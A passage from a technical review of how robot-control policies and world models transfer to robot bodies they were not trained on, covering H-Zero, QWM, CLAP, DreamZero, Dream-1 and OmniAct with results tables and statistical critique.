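With only a few training robots, the choice of robots can matter more than their number. In *H-Zero*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained policies on one to five existing robots and measured how much of an episode each policy completed before the robot fell. The table averages the policies' scores over the seven humanoids that were in none of the training sets. The A1 and Go2 are quadrupeds that the team trained to walk upright on their hind legs.

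| Training robots | Average share of episode completed |
|---|---|
| H1 | 0.27 |
| H1, N1 | 0.75 |
| H1, N1, G1 | 0.78 |
| H1, N1, GR1 | 0.81 |
| H1, N1, G1, A1 | 0.80 |
| H1, N1, G1, GR1, Go2 | 0.73 |

Adding a second robot to the training set produced nearly all the improvement. Scores on individual robots varied much more than the averages. On a humanoid called Adam, the policy trained on the H1 and N1 scored 0.12. Adding the GR1 raised this to 0.78, but the policy trained on all five robots scored only 0.36. Small differences between the averages may therefore be due to chance.

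*Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (Spraggett, 2025) found a similar pattern for robots that have fallen over. The study used seven simulated humanoids between 48 and 81 cm tall. The policy received no embodiment descriptor and controlled only the shoulder, elbow, hip, knee and ankle joints that all seven share. When trained on six robots and tested on the seventh, it stood the unseen robot up in 72 per cent of attempts if that robot was the Wolfgang, but in only 17 to 42 per cent if it was any of the others. Each figure is an average over ten separately trained policies.

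Spraggett then chose training sets that covered the range of sizes, masses and limb proportions without large gaps. Success on the Wolfgang rose from 37 per cent with one training robot to 86 per cent with four, then dipped when the set grew to six. A set of three very different robots, with nothing in between, gave at most 16 per cent success on either test robot. Adding a robot seems to help most when it is similar enough to the others for the policy to reuse what it has learned.

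In the same study, some specialist policies were a very weak baseline. Those trained only on the NUGUS, the tallest robot, mostly failed to make it stand up, whereas a shared policy that included the NUGUS in training succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts.

Changing what the policy outputs can reduce the need to train on many bodies. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026), a policy trained only on the Unitree Go1 also controlled quadrupeds of quite different sizes. The policy outputs settings for a rhythmic leg movement, and a separate calculation for each robot converts that movement into joint angles. Bohlinger and colleagues object that an earlier controller of this type ignored information about individual joints and worked only on robots with the same number of feet.

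### When a description helps

A descriptor can also make transfer worse. Lin and colleagues trained policies on the H1, N1 and G1 and compared three ways of using a descriptor. On the eight humanoids not used in training, a policy that received the descriptor completed an average of 0.32 of an episode, compared with 0.54 for one trained without it. (The paper's averages, 0.41 and 0.54, cover all 14 robots, including the three used in training.) The best result, 0.75, came from giving the descriptor only to the critic, a network that estimates future reward during training and is not used to control the robot afterwards.

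In *H-Zero*, the descriptors of the three training robots formed separate clusters, even when masses and motors varied widely. A policy can then use the descriptor just to tell the robots apart, without learning how a longer leg or a heavier trunk should change its actions. GENBOT-1K's hundreds of bodies give a policy far more opportunity to learn those relationships. This probably explains why a descriptor can work there and fail in *H-Zero*, although the networks also differ.

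A descriptor must also stay correct when the robot's body changes. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, a URMA policy ran on a real Go2 with its front right leg restricted to 30 per cent of its normal range. The policy succeeded in 2 of 10 trials when it used the description of an undamaged Go2, and in 8 of 10 when a second network estimated the new limits from recent movement. With the leg restricted to 10 per cent of its range, it succeeded in 0 of 10 trials with the undamaged description and 3 of 10 with the estimated limits.

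## Learned predictors applied to a body they were not trained on

GENBOT-1K's policies receive a description of the body and output motor commands. A body description can also be given to a world model, which learns to predict what will happen next from the current state and an action. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) argues that this is the better use of the description, because a robot's physics changes gradually as its legs get longer or its trunk gets heavier, whereas the best way to control it may change abruptly.

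In the toy model of a leaning robot, where b is the effect of one unit of command, a predictor extrapolates to a new body more easily than a policy does. Suppose the training robots have b = 0.5 and b = 1.5. To halve the lean at every step, the controller u = −k·x needs k = 1.2 for the first and k = 0.4 for the second. A policy that fits a straight line through those two gains gives k = −0.4 for a new robot with b = 2.5. It then pushes the robot in the direction it is already leaning and more than doubles the lean at every step. The effect of a command is linear in b, so a predictor that fits a straight line predicts the new robot's motion correctly, and the correct gain of 0.24 follows from that prediction.

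### A world model for eight quadrupeds

The paper's system, QWM (Quadrupedal World Model), describes a body with ten numbers, m, taken from the robot's description file: the lengths of the three leg segments, the direction in which the knees bend, the spacing of the hips along and across the body, the ratio of those spacings, the total mass, the trunk's share of that mass, and the motors' torque relative to the robot's weight. At every step, QWM also receives 48 readings, o, including joint angles and speeds, the body's velocity and tilt, and the commanded velocity.

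The network keeps a memory h and a second set of numbers z that describes the present moment:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1), m)

z(t) = q(h(t), o(t), m) when sensor readings are available

z(t) = p(h(t)) when they are not

a(t) = π(h(t), z(t))

The last three are random draws from distributions that the networks output. The third line lets the model run without a robot. It predicts z from memory alone, the policy π chooses an action, and the model computes the next h. Further outputs predict the reward and whether the robot has fallen. Researchers call running the model this way imagination. QWM's policy trains entirely on imagined sequences, while the world model learns from data collected in a physics simulator.

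Boston Dynamics' Spot collects about 350 reward points per episode and the ANYmal-D about 25, so Spot would dominate training if the rewards were not rescaled. QWM divides each robot's rewards by a running estimate of their spread, and no version without this step learned to walk.

### Seven robots in training, the eighth in the test

The team used eight commercial robots: three versions of the ANYmal, Unitree's A1, Go1, Go2 and B2, and Spot. For each test they left one robot out, trained from scratch on the other seven, froze all the weights and supplied the left-out robot's ten numbers. The main comparison is a policy that receives the same ten numbers but has no world model. A specialist serves as the upper reference. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, and each result is an average over five training runs.

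| Held-out robot | Measure | Same description, no world model | QWM | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal-D | Reward | 10.1 | 18.2 | 21.8 |
| ANYmal-D | Steps completed | 530 | 949 | 981 |
| Go1 | Reward | 23.1 | 35.5 | 39.7 |
| Go1 | Steps completed | 602 | 974 | 996 |
| B2 | Reward | −0.2 | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| B2 | Steps completed | 337 | 925 | 961 |

QWM recovered 83 per cent of the specialist's reward on the ANYmal-D and 89 per cent on the Go1. The policy without a world model recovered 46 and 58 per cent, although it had matched QWM on the training robots after about twice as much training. However, the training set included similar robots in both cases: two other ANYmals when the ANYmal-D was held out, and the A1 and Go2 when the Go1 was held out.

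The B2 is a harder case because its torque relative to weight is 2.3 standard deviations above the average of the other seven robots, and its mass (on a logarithmic scale) is 1.9 above. The team calls this mild extrapolation on both properties, in a combination that no training robot has. QWM still recovered 89 per cent of the specialist's reward, while the other policy's average reward fell below zero. The 89 per cent is approximate, because QWM's reward of 12.1 has a standard deviation of 4.2 across training runs. The difference in steps completed, 925 for QWM against 337 for the other policy, is much larger than its spread.

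QWM controlled a real Go1 and a real ANYmal-D for ten one-minute trials each without a fall. Ten trials without a fall are compatible with a true fall rate as high as 31 per cent. The average speed error was 0.34 metres per second on the Go1 and 0.30 on the ANYmal-D, compared with 0.31 and 0.28 for the specialists. These errors are large for commands of at most 1 metre per second in each direction, but the specialists' errors were almost as large. The hardware tests did not include the policy without a world model or the B2 robot. All the tests took place on flat ground, and every robot had four three-segment legs and twelve motors.

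The experiment also leaves out a step of the argument behind it. In the toy example, the predictor extrapolates to the new body and someone then computes a new controller from the prediction. QWM's policy was frozen along with everything else, so it never practised on imagined versions of the B2. The part of the model that predicts z without sensor readings isn't used on the robot either, because the readings are available there. The experiment therefore transferred a policy and the memory that supplies its inputs. The results show that training a world model produced a useful memory, but the experiment didn't test whether a new policy derived from the predictor would do better.

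### Does observed motion correct the description?

*Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* attributes QWM's advantage to combining the description m, which gives the model an initial estimate of the body, with z, which the model infers anew from each observation and which corrects for errors in that description.

Two sets of simulations support the idea that QWM tolerates a wrong description. In the first, the team randomly altered the description's nine continuous numbers by up to 20 per cent. QWM kept between 71 and 82 per cent of its episode length on the three held-out robots, and the other policy kept between 33 and 42 per cent. In the second, the description stayed the same but the robot changed. With 20 per cent less torque at every joint, QWM kept 75 to 80 per cent of its episode length and the other policy kept 44 to 47 per cent. With a payload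 of 20 per cent of the robot's mass, QWM kept 79 to 84 per cent and the other policy kept 50 to 58 per cent. Training had partly covered the payload change by varying mass, but it had not varied motor strength.

These differences are large, but they don't establish the explanation. The policy without a world model receives the same 48 readings at every step, so it too responds to what the robot is doing, but it has no memory. RMA and RAPTOR show that memory can help a policy cope with an unfamiliar load or motor even without a world model. A fair test would give the comparison policy the same ten numbers and a recurrent memory. The comparison policy also receives the description appended to the sensor readings. According to the paper, this can drown out the description, which is why QWM processes the two separately. Seven bodies may also be too few for any policy to learn how to use a description.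 Lin and colleagues found that a policy trained on three humanoids did worse with a description than without one.

The team recorded h and z while QWM controlled all eight robots. The values of h formed a separate cluster for each robot, but only 9.8 per cent of the variation in z was between robots. Since z contains almost nothing about the body, it can hardly contain a revised estimate of the body's mass, although the team takes the result as a sign that z is free to correct a bad description. z describes the current motion, and feedback on that motion can keep a robot from falling without any estimate of the body, as the toy model's fixed gain does.

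h could still contain a revised estimate of the payload. The team could test this by fitting a formula that predicts the actual payload from h, much as Eschmann and colleagues recovered thrust-to-weight ratios from RAPTOR's memory. The clusters in h aren't enough to show it, because the model feeds the description into h at every step and the clusters could simply reflect that description.

The held-out test also didn't include a version of QWM with memory but no description. On the eight training robots, such a version learned to stay upright for full episodes, though with a lower reward. The team left memory-only world models out of the held-out test because the ones it had compared with QWM never learned to control the training robots. But those models also lacked reward scaling, and QWM failed without it too.

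### Accurate prediction and good control

A model that predicts one step well may predict fifty steps badly. Suppose each prediction is off by at most ε, and the robot's motion multiplies any existing difference by L per step. After H steps the error is at most

ε·(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

For the uncontrolled toy robot, L is 1.1, and an error of 0.01 degrees per step grows to at most 0.16 degrees after 10 steps and 11.6 degrees after 50. If a policy responds to the predicted lean at every step by halving it, L is 0.5 and the error never exceeds 0.02 degrees. Practising a feedback policy in imagination is therefore less sensitive to prediction errors than planning a long sequence of fixed commands.

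QWM's prediction test shows that long-range accuracy can be misleading. The team recorded a robot's commands and used two predictors, QWM and a physics simulator set to the robot's nominal properties, to predict the next 45 steps of its motion. The error score is the squared error divided by the natural variation of the motion. For an unaltered robot, the simulator scored 0.03 and QWM 0.11. Adding a 10 per cent payload, without giving either predictor this information, raised the simulator's error to 0.28 and QWM's to 0.15. With 20 per cent less torque, the simulator's error reached 0.72. The paper attributes QWM's result to z capturing the true motion from observations, but neither predictor received any observations during those 45 steps.

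The team concludes that planning with the simulator could not restore control of an altered robot, but this doesn't follow. For example, a toy robot may have a true b of 0.8 while its model assumes b = 1. Given the real robot's commands and a starting lean of one degree, the model predicts a lean of 18 degrees in the opposite direction by step 45, when the real robot is upright. Yet the controller designed from that model, u = −0.6·x, brings the real robot upright, multiplying its lean by 0.62 at every step. The controller measures the lean again each time, so the model's error has only one step to grow.

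A model can also have good average accuracy and still lead to poor control, because a planner looks for the action with the best predicted outcome. Suppose a model correctly predicts the outcomes of 99 out of 100 possible actions, but for the last one it predicts that the robot will sprint when it would actually fall. If the sprint is the best predicted outcome, the planner will choose that action every time, and the robot will fall.

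Random errors cause a milder version of this problem. If 100 plans are equally good and the model's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the top-scoring plan will on average look 2.5σ better than it is, compared with about 1σ for four plans. A policy trained in imagination searches in a similar way, but more slowly, because each update favours actions that the model scores highly. New simulator data can expose the model's mistakes on the training robots, but its mistakes on a body with no data go undetected.

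### Video predictors and shared actions

Many world models for robot arms predict camera images. *CLAP* (Liu and Shorinwa, 2026) trains one that generates future frames from past frames and a series of planned actions. A bottle tips over in the same way whichever arm pushes it, so video of one robot should help with predictions for another. The actions are harder to share between robots, and videos of people have no recorded commands.

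CLAP tries three ways of expressing an action. The first is the position, orientation and opening of the gripper, given as seven numbers scaled to each robot's workspace. The second describes a similar movement in a short text, which loses precision. The third is a latent action, a code of 32 numbers inferred from video. An encoder computes the code from two frames, and a decoder reconstructs the later frame from the earlier one and the code. Because the code is so small, it mostly encodes what changed between the frames. Latent actions can be inferred from any video, but a robot cannot execute them. CLAP's combined method therefore trains with latent actions first, then replaces the network's action input with one for gripper poses and continues training on labelled robot recordings.

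A common action format seems to matter. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* reports that when each robot had a separate action format, predictions got worse as more robots were included in training. With CLAP, a model trained on many robots predicted about as well as one trained only on DROID, a large set of recordings from the Franka arm, but slightly less well than a single-robot model on a simpler dataset. Latent actions learned from human video alone gave much poorer predictions.

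These comparisons measure how closely the generated frames resemble real ones, which is a weak guide to control because most of an image shows the table and the background. If a misplaced gripper makes the brightness of 2 per cent of the pixels wrong by half the full range, and the rest of the frame is perfect, the frame scores 23 decibels on a standard measure of image accuracy. According to Liu and Shorinwa, earlier video models scored below 25 decibels on that simpler dataset. *DreamX* (2026) also uses latent actions, to turn a video of a human hand into one of a robot making the same movement. Its tests also score the video, but even a convincing video does not contain the robot's motor commands.

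CLAP's physical tests are more informative. On a real Franka arm, two existing VLAs, π0.5 and MolmoAct-2, each proposed two sequences of actions. CLAP generated a video of each outcome, and a separate vision-language model scored the first and last frames against the task. The arm carried out the best-scoring proposal, then the process repeated. This matched or beat both policies on all five tasks, with 20 trials per policy on each task. The planner had few prediction errors to exploit because it chose among only four proposals, all from competent policies. But the two policies struggled with different objects, so part of the gain probably came from having both available. A test that chose between them without the generated videos would show how much the predictions added.

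CLAP was trained only on single-arm robots, including the Franka. Its test on an unfamiliar body used the YAM, which has two arms. CLAP accepts seven action numbers and the YAM needs fourteen, so the planner gave it only the commands for whichever arm was due to move more. In ten trials on each of two tasks, the planner succeeded more often than the underlying policy and failed only once, when it dropped an object beside the bowl. But that policy had already been adapted to the YAM, so CLAP just had to rank its proposals, which is easier than controlling an unfamiliar body. Both physical tests also used the latent-action version with a small adapter, so they provide little evidence about the combined training method. Liu and Shorinwa acknowledge that CLAP still hallucinates events that would not happen.

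### Predicting video and actions together

A world action model needs no planner, because one network generates both the future frames and the actions that lead to them. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) introduced DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model of this kind. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) describes how DreamZero generates a short stretch of video together with a matching chunk of actions. While the robot carries out one chunk, the network generates the next from updated camera images, so prediction errors have little time to build up. The DreamZero team made the network 38 times faster to reach 7 updates a second.

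The paper reports that DreamZero did more than twice as well as leading VLAs on movements absent from its training. Adding 12 minutes of human video, or 20 minutes of video from other robots, improved its performance on unseen tasks by a relative 42 per cent or more, although the videos included no action data. DreamZero also transferred from the AgiBot G1 robot to the YAM after training on 30 minutes of unstructured practice data. It then performed tasks that were not in that data, but the transfer to the new body was few-shot.

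Even without a planner that selects for the model's mistakes, the video can look right while the actions don't fit the body. Vizuara AI Lab's *Experimental evaluation report* describes an attempt to adapt DreamZero to the SO-101, a small low-cost arm. The joint angles were off by 0.57 degrees on a training example, 2.3 degrees on a held-out one and 11.9 degrees on average in a zero-shot test. Errors of those sizes at the shoulder of an arm with a 30 cm reach would move the gripper by about 3 mm, 12 mm and 6 cm. The adaptation trained only a small add-on to the network, so the zero-shot error may not represent the best that DreamZero can do.

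Members of the DreamZero team founded Dream Labs, which released Dream-1, a world action model, in October 2026. The company's *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) reports that Dream-1 controls two-armed robots with parallel grippers without any data from them. The page shows 27 unfamiliar robots in simulation, with up to five "picked rollouts" each, and 21 clips of real robots. One of the robots is the PR2, a research machine first released 18 years earlier. Further clips come from 12 partner sites. The clips cover an unusual variety of robots, but they are a selection of successful runs and so cannot show how often the model fails. Dream Labs describes the results as "early signs" of zero-shot transfer to new bodies.

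吕 (2026) reports in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Dream-1 had an average task score of 59 per cent in the company's own evaluation, at about one-sixteenth of the cost per attempt of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is an average benchmark score, not a success rate on unfamiliar robots, and the article cautions against reading it as a success rate in homes or factories.

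Dream-1 outputs gripper positions and leaves the joint angles to each robot's own software, so the network does not have to account for much of the difference between bodies. According to 吕, Dream-1 does not plan the path of the whole arm, so it can fail near obstacles, at joint limits or on arms that move very differently. It doesn't cover walking, many-fingered hands or whole-body control. The company offers further training on a few demonstrations where zero-shot control isn't good enough.

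One partner site, Robocurve, runs independent benchmarks so that people need not rely on unverified demonstration videos, according to Y Combinator's *Robocurve*. The obvious next test would be a fixed number of runs on robots that Dream Labs had not chosen. Other kinds of model would be worth testing too. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that in November 2026 two general-purpose language models held the top two places in its index of robot-control benchmarks, ahead of every dedicated robot architecture, and that most real-robot tasks remained unsolved.

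## Robot arms outside the training set: OmniAct

A walking policy can do much of its job without cameras, because the ground is always under the robot's feet. An arm has to reach objects that it can locate only through cameras, so its policy must relate the arm's joints and gripper to what the images show. A description like GENBOT-1K's isn't enough, because it gives each joint's position on the robot but not relative to a cup on the table.

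The arm's shape also determines which grasps are possible. An arm with its shoulder 30 cm above the table, two 30 cm links and a 15 cm gripper can reach a small object up to 58 cm away with the gripper pointing straight down, which keeps the wrist 15 cm above the table. If the gripper comes in at 20 degrees to the table, the limit is 69 cm. If an object is 65 cm away, this arm can therefore grasp it from the side but not from above, while an arm with longer links could use either grasp.

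Robot hands have the same problem. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), a policy trained on the Allegro hand learned to turn a cube using joints that move sideways. It failed almost completely on two hands without equivalent joints.

A policy that outputs only gripper positions, like Dream-1, is easy to share between arms, but it may output a grasp position that a particular arm can't reach. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, describes the evidence for zero-shot manipulation on an unfamiliar arm as thin, with a few systems tested on a few pairs of arms. It reports clearer results for navigation, where wheeled, legged and flying robots can all follow the same velocity commands and an onboard controller handles the differences.

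A team based mainly at the University of Washington published the OmniAct policy in November 2026. OmniAct takes the opposite approach to Dream-1. It receives a description of the arm and predicts how each joint should move.

### Eight hundred thousand arms with a demonstration each

A program generates each candidate arm from a random seed, which determines the arm's joints, links, motors, mass and appearance. According to *OmniAct*, 84.4 per cent of candidates fail a self-collision check, and 97.5 per cent of the rest can't reach a set of typical grasps. About one candidate in 250 passes both checks.

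Arms with more joints pass the checks far more often. The pass rate is 0.016 per cent for six joints, 0.299 per cent for seven and 0.653 per cent for eight. If the program proposed all three types equally often, fewer than 2 per cent of the arms that passed would have six joints. Many inexpensive commercial arms have six, so such screening may leave too few of the robots that people are most likely to buy in the training data.

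A planner then moved each surviving arm through tasks in simulated rooms, such as picking up an object, placing it next to another, or opening a drawer. The team rotated the grasps at random and accepted any that the arm could reach. A little over a third of the runs succeeded, and the team kept only those. The demonstrations therefore include grasps from above, from the side and in between, depending on the arm and the object.

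The final 2,740-hour collection has 1,029,605 demonstrations over 800,196 bodies, or about 1.3 per body. With so few demonstrations of each arm, a policy gains little by using the description only to recognise individual robots, as the policies in *H-Zero* apparently did.

### The arm's joints in each camera's coordinates

Camera images and joint readings don't always identify the arm. *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of the Piper and Piper-X arms, which have the same sensors and number of joint readings but different geometry. A policy without a description of the arm has no direct indication of which one it is controlling.

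OmniAct represents the arm as a graph whose nodes are the joints, the fingertips and a reference point on the gripper. The robot's software calculates each node's position from the current joint angles. It then converts the position from the robot's coordinates to the camera's:

p(camera) = R·p(robot) + t

where R and t describe the camera's orientation and position relative to the robot. Each node also carries its direction of movement, its joint type and its current angle, measured from the middle of its range. The policy receives a separate copy of every node for each camera.

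Suppose the gripper is 10 cm to the right of a camera's centre line and 90 cm in front of the camera, and a cup is 25 cm to the right and 95 cm in front. The gripper has to move 15 cm to the right and 5 cm further from the camera. The policy still has to judge the cup's position from the images, but not the arm's. The method depends on knowing where the cameras are, so if someone knocks a camera out of place, every node will be wrong until somebody measures that camera's position again.

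The network is a transformer with about 400 million parameters that processes the nodes together with the images and the instruction. Each node can attend to every other, and the number of links between two nodes only adjusts how strongly one attends to the other. Some earlier policies passed information only between neighbouring joints. He and Xu cite a study in which a transformer without that restriction did as well or better, apparently because information passed from joint to joint degraded over many steps.

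OmniAct assigns joints to its 12 output slots starting from the gripper, so the joints nearest the gripper occupy the same slots on every arm. The network predicts a change in angle for each joint (or in length, for a sliding joint) and a change in the gripper's position and orientation, and both predictions contribute to the movement. The network predicts 31 steps at a time, and the robot executes 8 before the policy takes new images.

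OmniAct learns these actions by flow matching. If y is a demonstrated sequence of actions and ε is random noise, training mixes the two,

x(s) = (1 − s)·ε + s·y

for a random s between 0 and 1, and teaches the network to predict y − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. In use, the policy starts with fresh noise and moves it step by step in the predicted direction until it becomes an action sequence. This suits data with several good grasps per object. Training by squared error, as for RAPTOR's student, would average a grasp from above and a grasp from the side, and the result might be neither. With flow matching, different starting noise can lead to one grasp or the other. Training leaves out the slots that an arm doesn't use.

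### The held-out benchmark

The team kept some arms and rooms out of training, then tested the policy on 2,000 episodes of up to 500 steps, each with an unseen arm in an unseen room. The comparison policies include UMI, a method built around a hand-held gripper with a camera, and its extension UMI-on-Air, both retrained on OmniAct's demonstrations. The team also trained a version of UMI with all the camera views, which amounts to OmniAct without the graph.

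| Policy | Training data | Pick up (%) | Pick and place (%) | Close (%) | All six tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | Generated arms | 70.4 | 59.6 | 71.8 | 63.0 |
| UMI, all views (no graph) | Generated arms | 65.4 | 48.7 | 68.9 | 57.9 |
| UMI-on-Air | Generated arms | 24.9 | 7.6 | 44.3 | 21.4 |
| UMI, wrist camera only | Generated arms | 23.4 | 7.6 | 45.2 | 21.1 |
| π0.5 | Includes the real Franka | 1.9 | 5.1 | 69.2 | 17.8 |
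| MolmoAct2, Franka version | Includes the real Franka | 1.5 | 2.9 | 60.0 | 14.7 |
| DreamZero | Includes the real Franka | 0.7 | 2.5 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| MolmoAct2, YAM version | Includes the real YAM | 0.2 | 2.9 | 20.7 | 4.4 |

The graph adds 5.1 points overall. It adds 11 points for picking and placing but almost nothing for opening, where the scores are 60.9 and 60.6 per cent. Removing the camera views from outside the arm has a far larger effect, lowering the score by another 36.8 points. On arms like those in training, the policy can evidently get most of the information it needs about the body from images and joint readings.

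π0.5's overall score of 17.8 per cent hides a sharp split between tasks. It closes things almost as reliably as OmniAct, probably because closing a drawer needs only a push, but it hardly ever picks anything up. Its unfamiliarity with the arms isn't the only possible cause, because it learned from real images and the benchmark is simulated. A separate test on a simulated Franka helps to separate the two effects. There, π0.5 picked up the object in 29.5 per cent of episodes, against 1.9 per cent on the generated arms, while its score for closing barely changed. The scenes in the two tests come from the same collection, so most of the fall in picking is probably due to the change of arm.

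OmniAct had never trained on the Franka, but it scored 69.1 per cent in that test. MolmoBot, a policy trained in simulation with the Franka, scored 63.0 per cent. The Franka-trained policies did better at closing, where OmniAct scored 52.8 per cent.

The team also tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on picking up, placing and opening. It succeeded in 41.1 per cent of episodes within 500 steps and 54.8 per cent within 1,000, compared with OmniAct's 64.7 per cent within 500. π0.5 succeeded in 10.1 per cent on the same three tasks. Extra steps helped GPT-6 Astra so much because it kept trying new approaches after failing. Its percentages imply only about 73 episodes, so its 10-point deficit at 1,000 steps could be due to chance, but its 24-point deficit at 500 steps is too large to be.

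### Training on fewer arms

OmniAct's success rate was 63.0 per cent with the full training set, 56.5 per cent with half the arms, and 36.2 per cent with an eighth of them, about 100,000. Performance on GENBOT-1K's four-legged and six-legged robots had levelled off at around 100 training bodies, whereas OmniAct was still improving at several hundred thousand.

Each arm has only one or two demonstrations, so removing seven-eighths of the arms also removes about seven-eighths of the demonstrations, along with many of the objects and room layouts in them. The team kept training length the same, but the smaller sets had less variety of every kind, so the results don't show that arms need thousands of times more bodies than legs do. Ai, Dai and colleagues separated the effect of the number of bodies from that of the amount of data for walking robots by recording more data from fewer bodies. The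 equivalent test here would be to record eight times as many demonstrations from 100,000 arms.

### Franka and OpenYAM

For the physical tests, the team ran the policies without further training on two real arms, the Franka, which is common in research, and the OpenYAM. The OpenYAM is small and light, and had a gripper with fine tips that none of the policies had trained with. The task was to pick up an object and place it on a target. On each arm, the team tested every policy from the same 20 starting arrangements, some of them at the limit of the arm's reach.

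| Policy | Franka | OpenYAM |
|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | 14/20 | 13/20 |
| UMI, all views (no graph) | 11/20 | 0/20 |
| UMI-on-Air | 1/20 | 0/20 |
| UMI, wrist camera only | 1/20 | 0/20 |
| MolmoAct2, version for each arm | 14/20 | 7/20 |
| LAP-3B | 8/20 | 0/20 |
| DreamZero | 15/20 | not supported |
| π0.5 | 13/20 | not supported |
| MolmoBot | 8/20 | not supported |

The most informative comparison is between OmniAct and the policy without the graph, because they share their training data and cameras. The graph seemed to make little difference on the Franka, where OmniAct succeeded 14 times and the policy without the graph 11 times. If the two were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time (two-sided Fisher p ≈ 0.51). On the OpenYAM, OmniAct succeeded 13 times and the policy without the graph failed every time, a difference that would arise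 by chance about once in 80,000 times.

Scale is a possible explanation. In a single image, a small arm near the camera can look much like a large one further away, and nearly all the training arms were larger than the OpenYAM. The graph removes this ambiguity by giving every joint's position in metres. It contains no information about mass or motor strength, though, so OmniAct must have compensated for the OpenYAM's weak motors in some other way, probably by correcting its movements after each new set of images.

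The difference, however firm, was measured on only one robot, this OpenYAM. Repeating the comparison on other small arms would show whether the graph helps in general or whether the policy without it had particular difficulty with this one.

OmniAct succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and MolmoAct2 in 7 of 20. This is weak evidence of a real difference (p ≈ 0.11), despite the claim in the paper's abstract of "nearly twice the success rate". A test that compared the policies on each starting arrangement might be more sensitive.

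MolmoAct2 isn't an ideal specialist for this test either. *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes 720 hours of demonstrations on a pair of YAM arms, so the policy had extensive training on this type of arm. But the gripper was new to it too, and the task needed only one of the two arms it had learned to control. MolmoAct2 often failed when the object was further away than the target or partly hidden behind it. A policy trained on this exact arm and gripper would better show what is achievable.

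LAP-3B, a policy pretrained to express robot actions in language, had been expected to transfer. *LAP* (2026) reports an average success rate of over 50 per cent on three unfamiliar arms, one of them a YAM. The OmniAct paper gives LAP-3B's success rate on that YAM as 30 per cent. At that rate, a run of 20 trials would fail every time less than once in a thousand runs. Some difference between the two set-ups must therefore have mattered, perhaps the gripper, the cameras or the choice of objects, and the arm's model alone does not reliably predict whether a policy will work on it.

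### Different grasps for different arms

OmniAct also describes how the policy approached objects. On the OpenYAM, it picked up a cube from above but turned the gripper level with the table to take a knife from the side. On the Lite6, a shorter arm, it approached an object at the edge of the arm's reach with the gripper about 20 degrees from the table. On the OpenYAM, which could easily reach the same distance, it approached from above. The Lite6 result matches the worked example at the start of the section, where lowering the gripper to 20 degrees added 11 cm of reach.

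These are individual runs, and the paper doesn't report how often each grasp occurred or what the policy without the graph did in the same situations. Much of this behaviour may come from the varied grasps in the training data, since a policy trained only on grasps from above could hardly have learned the others.

### How far each arm was from the training data

Both real arms were "unseen", but one was less familiar than the other. The team measured this by calculating each arm's percentile among the generated arms on several physical quantities. A percentile of 1.2, for example, means that 1.2 per cent of the generated arms had a lower value.

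| Quantity | Median of generated arms | Franka | Franka's percentile | OpenYAM | OpenYAM's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the arm (kg) | 10.2 | 18.3 | 94.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Reach (m) | 1.26 | 1.21 | 43.3 | 0.76 | 1.2 |
| Force limit | 2,293 | 100,000 | 82.2 | 19 | 1.2 |
| Stiffness of the joints | 1,216 | 3,500 | 90.0 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Distance to nearest generated arm | 0.116 | 0.065 | 15.8 | 0.545 | 98.9 |

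The last row combines several properties into a single distance from each real arm to the most similar generated arm, and compares it with the same distance for the generated arms. The OpenYAM is further from its nearest neighbour than 98.9 per cent of the generated arms are from theirs, while the Franka is closer than most.

Percentiles for single quantities can't replace this distance, because they don't measure how an arm's properties combine. The Franka looks unusual by percentile, since it is heavier than almost 95 per cent of the generated arms and has stiffer joints than 90 per cent. Its distance is small because some generated arms have a similar combination of properties. Conversely, an arm could have an ordinary reach, mass and stiffness but combine them in a way that no training arm does.

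*OmniAct* doesn't define the distance, which limits its use. A common choice would be

d(x) = minᵢ √( Σₖ ((xₖ − xᵢₖ)/σₖ)² )

where x lists the new arm's properties, xᵢ lists those of training arm i, and σₖ is the spread of property k across the training arms. Without the division by σₖ, the force limits, which run to 100,000, would swamp the reach, which varies by about a metre. The choice of properties matters as well. The team treats the OpenYAM's gripper as an additional novelty, separate from the figures in the table, and a distance based on the arm's mechanics would also miss a change of camera or a delay in the commands.

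Even an imperfect measure of distance from the training robots makes a claim of transfer much easier to interpret. If the team had tested only the Franka, it would have had little reason to think that the graph mattered, and the policy without the graph would have seemed to transfer to unfamiliar arms. Dream Labs gives no comparable figure for its clips of Dream-1 on unfamiliar robots, so a reader can't tell how many of those robots resemble ones in the training data.

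Sorting the benchmark results by each arm's distance from the training arms would show how quickly each policy's success declines, and it would require no new hardware. If the held-out arms are spread like the rest, more than a thousand of them should be at least as isolated as the OpenYAM, so the analysis would not depend on a single robot at the edge of the range.

### Supplying the objects' positions instead

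Magassouba (2026), in *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution*, reports strong transfer with the Screw Attention Policy, which receives no description of the arm. The policy has about 30,000 learned parameters and was trained on 2,000 human demonstrations with one simulated arm. Separate software estimates the position and orientation of every object, and the policy receives these relative to the gripper. The policy gets no images or joint readings. It outputs the gripper's speed and rotation, and each robot's own controller calculates the joint movements.

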